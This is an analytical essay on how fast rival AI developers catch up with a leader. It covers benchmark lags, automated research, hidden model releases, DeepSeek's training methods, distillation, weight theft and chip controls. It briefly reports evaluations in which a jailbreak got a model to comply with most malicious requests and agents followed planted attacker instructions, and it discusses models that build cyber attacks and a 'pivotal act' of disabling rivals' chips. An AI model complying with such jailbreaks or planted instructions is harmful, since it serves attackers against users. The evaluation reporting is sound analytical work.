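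A small difference in accuracy can make a large difference to the length of task an AI can finish. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 693. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, although the second can do a task ten times as long. A pivotal act would presumably be a very long task, so the leader could keep a decisive advantage after most benchmarks had stopped showing one.

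The sequel therefore predicts that capabilities will converge in some fields but not others. Even where they converge, the leader may first pull further ahead for a long time. The result least favourable to the shrinking-window argument would be convergence in the abilities the leader needs to stop its rivals. The most favourable would be a low, fixed threshold for causing a catastrophe and no limit on the abilities a pivotal act requires.

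### Will AI that does research lengthen the lead?

None of these models allows for the leader using its AI to make better AI, which developers were doing on a large scale by late 2026. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that large investors could deploy more automated researchers, and more capable ones, than anyone else.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent time in a day. The company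 still described people as central to AI development. Staff presumably give agents the tasks they think agents can handle, so the share of all research that agents complete without help is probably well below 46 per cent.

Pretraining progress has sped up even more sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The formula in *Meek Models* predicts instead that each year's fall will be smaller than the last unless effective compute starts growing much faster.

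It isn't clear that automated research caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

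Capabilities have accelerated less than loss has. METR reviewed Anthropic's progress from inside the company from August to October 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold figure, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Growth in training compute did not explain the change.

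In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist questions whether AI's contribution to research explains Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have done much research. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was the likely cause, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time boost a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise links the earlier speed-up to reasoning models. It found acceleration on three of four measures, and the exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. If nostalgebraist is right, followers can expect the same boost when they master the method, and much of the leader's extra speed will be temporary.

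#### Does a shortage of compute limit the feedback?

If AI speeds up research, better AI would produce better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, and a lead of a few months could become enormous. The main reason to doubt this is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress.

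A simple calculation shows how strong the limit could be. If a fraction *s* of a project's time goes on work that AI can do, and AI does that work *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, making the other half ten times faster speeds it up only 1.8-fold, and even instant thinking would at most double its pace. Waiting would limit the speedup even more if the most valuable algorithms show their benefits only in large training runs, as the experiments with transformers and LSTMs suggested, because small, cheap tests would not reveal those benefits.

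The formula assumes that researchers go on running the same experiments. With much more thinking available, they could choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones earlier or learn more from each. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. But the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones. The roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic does not show which effects are stronger. METR found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task on its own, so the strongest form of the feedback remains untested.

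A compute shortage would slow the leader down without necessarily helping followers, who usually have fewer chips and can run fewer experiments. What matters more for the window is whether the leader can keep its gains to itself. In the earlier example, suppose that the dangerous capability requires 16 times the leader's present effective investment. With costs falling fourfold a year, the leader arrives in two years and the mid-sized company in four. Now let automated research double the pace of progress, so that costs fall 16-fold a year:

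| Who benefits from the faster progress? | Leader arrives | Company arrives | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (progress stays at the old pace) | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Only the leader | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years |
| Both | Year 1 | Year 2 | 1 year |

So the same acceleration can lengthen the window by half or cut it in half. The real situation is in between, because leading companies sell access to capable agents but keep their newest models and many of their methods private. Followers can use the agents they buy access to for their own research. Automated research is therefore most likely to produce a long lead if a developer stops releasing its best models and uses them internally.

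### Why the true lead is hard to see

Outsiders usually compare the dates on which companies release their models. A developer may have finished a model months earlier and be using it for research already. If the leader held its model back for *x* months and the follower held back its own for *y*, then:

true lag = lag between releases + *x* − *y*

If the leader waits six months to release a finished model and the follower waits one, a follower that releases four months after the leader is nine months behind. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the release dates exaggerate the lead. A military project that never releases anything would not show up in this comparison.

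Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that publishing the company's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands. Those figures include one for an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, but Cotra and colleagues left that model out when they fitted their trend. METR had much more access to Anthropic's unreleased work than most outsiders, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

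The public evidence does not suggest a vast hidden lead at Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compares unreleased models on METR's chart with public ones of the same date. Two of the unreleased models differed from their public counterparts by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. But dprkay took them to be different versions of the same underlying models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long Anthropic keeps an entirely new model private.

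The leader knows what its own unreleased models can do but, like everyone else, can only guess at its rivals', so it cannot know how much time it has for verification. It may overestimate its rivals and rush for no reason, or underestimate them and still be checking its own models when they catch up.

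## How long do followers take to catch up now?

Several groups now measure the catch-up lag, the time between a leader's model and the first follower's model of equal ability. Their 2026 estimates range from about two months to ten. Most of these estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. This is close to comparing the United States with China, since nearly all the leading Chinese developers release their weights and the leading American ones do not.

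### From test scores to months

To compute a lag, researchers first place models on a single scale of ability. A common tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Since σ(0) = 1/2, a model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ has an even chance of success. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels from the ratio of their odds, which therefore depends only on the difference between their abilities. A statistical procedure finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

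The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used this method to evaluate V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)).

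The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro matters more on harder tasks. When GPT-5.5 has a 99 per cent chance of solving a task, V4 Pro has about an 89 per cent chance, but that falls to about 7 per cent when GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance, so easy tests make the two models look alike.

The second step is to find when the frontier first reached the follower's score. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. The American frontier had gained about 460 points since then, or 54 a month. At that rate, the statistical uncertainty in V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks.

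On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. The six-month difference from CAISI's estimate of eight months is far too large to be sampling error, and most of it seems to come from which tests each side used. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. Its eight-month figure is an average over abilities with very different lags. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro was never more than three points behind.

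### Other measurements

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used much the same method on a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, released in June. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found that the model performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

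Epoch AI ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day in a period, its researchers take the best open-weight model so far and find the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. They then average the gaps between the two dates. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones, using a slightly different rule. The longest gap in that comparison, 14 months, ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch uses a separate index for hacking ability, and Barry placed Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 on it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

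The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. One of the network tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven on the networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the networks, performing below a model that was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier when it was released.

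*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first passing some score on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing it too, rather than using a single scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka counts back from the day each model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with the same score on one index.

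| Source | Models and period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open weights, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open weights, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| AISI | Open weights on cyber tasks, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Open weights on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
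| Barry | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open weights, 2026 | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Mozilla | Open weights, length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, does not estimate the lag in months, but it shows that a model can score points without completing an attack. The study tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, on 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it earned those points in the earlier stages and never reached the last one, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American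 models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps to the American models' 28.5, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

If the danger lies in the last stage, a model with a third of the marks may pose almost none of it. But a follower soon had the missing ability. At the end of September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as the company's Mythos Preview could when it was announced five months earlier.

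### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 index points between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. It has separately estimated that the best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that rate, 8 points represents nearly seven months of progress, but Epoch reports a lag of four months.

The difference comes mainly from how Epoch treats uncertainty. Its researchers refit the index many times on resampled benchmark scores. They count an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the refits. A follower can therefore "catch up" with a model that is probably better than it is. At 14 points a year, four months equals 4.7 points, so the rule in effect adds about three points to the follower's score. When Epoch requires the follower's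 central score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The remaining month probably arises because the frontier rises in jumps rather than in a straight line.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows the effect on a single model. It scored 151.6, and the first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. If differences under three points count as noise, the first clearly better closed model was Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 February, and the lag is about two and a half months. The comparison between countries allows a difference of only one point, so its seven-month lag isn't directly comparable with the four-month lag for open weights. A leader planning around its window might reasonably use the figure that ignores small differences as a warning and the strict one as its best guess.

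#### Which tests, and under what conditions?

The gap between public and private test results in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that open-weight developers train on benchmark questions, or on very similar tasks, more than closed developers do. Even results released on the same day can imply different lags. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, by 84.5 per cent to 83.8, which on its own would suggest no lag, but trailed it at exploiting them, by 54.4 per cent to 78.0.

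Private tests are also biased, sometimes in ways that exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty settings there can make a model perform worse without anyone noticing. Testers may also fail to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Another possible source of bias is that OpenAI funded one of the private benchmarks and has access to most of its problems.

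AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens, although the cost of those tokens varied widely. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low cost per attempt matters if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, will more likely than not succeed at least once in seven attempts, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. The simulated networks had no defenders who could have noticed failed attempts.

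#### When does the clock stop?

A lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

Suppose a leader improves steadily, and every four months a follower releases a model as good as the leader's best from two months before. The follower is two months behind on release day and six months behind just before its next release. A capability that the leader gains at a random moment stays exclusive for two to six months, and four on average. Release-day figures like Raschka's therefore tend to be shorter than the window for a typical capability. The stopwatch method counts the older gaps that a release closes as well as the newest one, which is another reason it gives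 longer lags.

All these figures are also based on public models, so they don't include any extra time that a leader holds its models back, as Raschka and Epoch AI both warn.

#### Is the lag shrinking?

The measurements differ on the size of the gap, and even more on whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, and the stopwatch analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7. In Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap in less than a year if it continued.

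Such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index to predict the day when the gap would reach zero. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Comparisons over several years are also difficult because old benchmarks become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. SemiAnalysis therefore scored models against the best of their own era. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

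### The nearest follower is usually American

Premise 2 is about any follower, and a comparison of open with closed models leaves out the closest ones. Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates makes it possible to work out how soon another company matched each record-setting model:

| Record-setting model | First match from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
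| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

The average is 49 days. It is a little too low, because it leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro, which no other company in the table had matched after twelve weeks. Many of the differences are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so it isn't always clear who was leading. But for public models in this period, the second company was weeks behind the first.

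### Six months and two years

In Yudkowsky's argument, a careless rival catches up after six months and five other actors after two years. Judging by ordinary benchmarks, both estimates are too long. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Google matched its score in November, Anthropic in February, Meta in early April, and Moonshot and Alibaba on the same day later that month. Five other developers had therefore caught up within eight and a half months. Alibaba's margin was tiny, but even if it actually fell slightly short, the pace was more than twice as fast as Yudkowsky assumes.

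Open weights can increase the number of actors much faster still, because anyone with enough chips can run a published model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. But a developer that thought its model could destroy the world might not publish the weights, so this route depends on how careful followers are as well as how skilled they are.

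Yudkowsky's six months is the time the first careless follower takes to catch up, and a benchmark can't identify that follower. If the companies a few weeks behind are as cautious as the leader, the relevant lag may be the four to ten months of the open-weight developers, or longer. Six months falls inside that range. Premise 2 is about right as a description of how AI capabilities have spread since 2023.

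### Would a world-ending capability spread as quickly?

All these lags come from a market where leaders sell access to their models soon after building them. A leader that kept a dangerous capability to itself would give followers less to copy, so the measured lags may understate how long followers would take to catch up in the case the argument describes.

The tests also favour followers, who can practise on anything that has a clear score, but there is no benchmark for a pivotal act such as disabling every rival's chips. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the gap is larger on real work than on private tests, because closed developers have more customers and more varied data. AISI declined to predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the leaders' latest jumps in hacking ability.

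Those jumps are a reason to distrust averages. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models had kept their usual lag behind that trend, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 doing the same kind of work after five months, so the followers sped up too, though we can't conclude from one case that they always will.

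A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is in power, which step 5 of the argument depends on. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and task length doubling every 5.5 months, the leader's model can handle tasks only 1.74 times as long as a follower's can. That is a modest advantage for anyone who hopes to overpower every competitor. The same lag would give the leader an overwhelming advantage only if progress were much faster.

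If a follower stole the leader's weights, the window could be much shorter than any of these figures, because the follower would only need to copy the files and find chips to run them.

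## What did DeepSeek's 2025 releases show about how followers catch up?

The best-documented case of a follower catching up is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, which published detailed papers on how it trained its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many standard tests. R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of both of its models.

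V3 attracted little public attention, but R1 caused a panic. DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and the share price of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, fell by about 17 per cent. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors worried that cheap models would threaten the companies that dominated AI, including Nvidia. The Trump administration later directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Baidu, a Chinese company that had kept its models closed, began releasing their weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

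DeepSeek spent the following months improving the same design. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists an updated V3 in March and, in May, a theorem-proving model and an updated R1 (R1-0528). DeepSeek had released V3.1 by September.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of its network are split into small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks 8 out of 256 for each token, alongside a shared expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every weight would have taken 18 times as many. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, and the usual remedy, a penalty for imbalance, can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered an expert's routing score when it was overloaded and raised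 it when it was underused.

Attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the earlier ones, normally requires the model to store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. On long texts, these lists fill the chips' memory. V3 compresses each key and value into one much shorter list and reconstructs them when needed. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many long answers.

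DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory and lets the chips calculate faster. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), nobody had previously shown that this method worked on such a large model. The engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating. This was especially useful on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections to comply with American export rules.

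R1's reasoning came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared them with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code. Each answer received a reward *r*, from which DeepSeek calculated its advantage over the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

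Training then makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Older methods train a second neural network to estimate how well the model should do, but comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve.

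DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way alone, without any worked examples. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work. But its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself on thousands of readable examples before starting reinforcement learning.

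### What did the $5.6 million pay for?

The two papers give the chip time for each stage and price it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
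| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million, and R1 added 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000. These figures cover only the final runs. DeepSeek says V3's total leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, which would include any failed runs. Both totals also leave out salaries and the price of buying chips, and R1's leaves out trials with a smaller model on older chips.

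The omitted costs were probably far larger than the published ones. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and V3's final run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Another company could repeat the work for roughly $6 million if it already had DeepSeek's recipe and equally good data, but DeepSeek did not publish its data. Developing the recipe took an organisation with far more money than that, so very few developers can follow the leader this closely, though many more can afford to copy the first follower.

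### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Many people took the releases to mean that neither American spending nor American export controls delayed followers for long. Josephson notes that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and used more powerful chips. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek had a working version even sooner, since in December it was already using an R1-series model to teach V3 reasoning in the later part of V3's training.

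In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should now have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be enough weaker than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost that much and behind it if Sonnet cost less. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money. This time, a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

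Amodei's arithmetic is plausible, though outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost, and he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. His account supports premise 2 better than the alarmed reading does. If V3 was on trend, leaders should expect other competent companies with enough chips to match it, whereas they could have hoped that nobody would repeat a rare breakthrough.

His forecast about R1 has proved less accurate. He wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, which meant several companies could build good reasoning models for a while. He expected this to end quickly as budgets grew. Nearly two years later, several Chinese companies were still only months behind.

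NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. Another comparison, across 13 tests, found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less to use on average.

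CAISI also tested security. With a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow instructions an attacker had planted. The announcement is openly partisan (in it, the commerce secretary declares that "American AI dominates") and doesn't estimate DeepSeek's lag in months, but it suggests that DeepSeek still trailed on practical work after matching o1 on mathematics. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind.

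### Published methods and open weights

Much of V3's design came from the open literature. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts through a 2020 Google system and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. DeepSeek's own methods then spread. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, says that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models may have drawn on R1 in some way.

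A leader can stop publishing its methods, but the o1 case suggests that this delays followers by only months. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers and hid the reasoning behind them, yet DeepSeek caught up in four months. It helped that everyone knew a reasoning model could work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first one did. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Some of the delay may also come from training rather than secrecy, since even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

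Open weights remove even that delay. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The leader can keep its own weights private, and its government can forbid other domestic companies to release theirs, but neither can recall weights that people have already copied or stop a foreign follower from publishing. If one follower releases the weights of a dangerous model, the other followers' caution does little to limit who can get it. Companies also change their minds about open models. Meta championed them in 2024 and had moved away from them by early 2026, while Baidu moved towards them.

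### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several open models from Alibaba and Meta, using 800,000 examples it had assembled while building R1. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model then scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, a maths exam, close to R1's 79.8. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5 and a 1.5-billion one 28.9, so small models learned much less of the skill.

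Accusations against Chinese companies go back to R1, which researchers at OpenAI reportedly believed DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model would contain some AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications showed it was probably unnecessary.

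In 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. By September, American agencies had made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought distillation was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

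The public evidence against Moonshot is circumstantial. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at building software attacks. This is consistent with training on Claude's answers, which would have included few examples of such attacks because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for them. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by September, so blocking the requests did not keep the ability from followers for long.

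Researchers disagree about how much distillation matters. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. For comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American ones do, and use distillation mainly because it is cheaper. R1-Zero is good evidence for the paper's view of reinforcement learning, since it learned to reason without worked examples. But training it took about two-thirds of R1's total chip time, and a follower in a hurry would rather buy copied answers in an afternoon than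 spend weeks on reinforcement learning.

To make distillation harder, the leader can hide its models' reasoning, watch for customers who send suspicious numbers of queries, and sell its best models only to customers it has vetted. Companies can also warn each other. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes joint action by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a White House memorandum, and bills in both houses of Congress. The essay objects that the Americans are treating a widely accepted technique as theft. The surest protection is to keep the model off the market entirely, but the leader would then lose most of the income that pays for its chips.

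### Staff and theft

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, but nobody has measured how much this shortens the lag between leader and followers. Epoch AI notes that some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral and that others move towards the richest companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. High pay and easy visas therefore help the leader keep its researchers and their knowledge, and a government that drove foreign researchers out would help followers catch up faster.

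Stealing the weights would save a follower the most time. The well-known accusations against DeepSeek concern outputs and chips, so its rise is little evidence of how likely such a theft is. It does show how little data a thief would have to take. At one byte per weight, V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A leader can restrict which employees have access to the weights and cap how much data can leave the computers that hold them. These precautions take time to build, so the leader needs them in place before the window opens.

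### Chips

Chips are what a government can control most easily, because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. DeepSeek's chips show where the controls had gaps. The first American rules, in October 2022, allowed exports of the H800, and the government banned it only a year later, so DeepSeek probably bought its H800s legally. The H20, another cut-down chip, was still legal to export in January 2025. Amodei thought that DeepSeek must have smuggled any H100s it had, though Nvidia described DeepSeek's advances as fully compliant with the rules. Amodei argued that smugglers can move a few tens of thousands of chips, but that it would be hard to smuggle a million or to hide a trade worth $100 billion.

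Controls may also push followers to become more efficient. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which reports on a Stanford analysis, describes Chinese companies' use of mixture of experts as a direct response to the controls. But the technique is older than the controls, and Amodei denied that they were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Josephson expects controls to slow followers down overall, because discovering and testing the most valuable algorithms requires large experiments.

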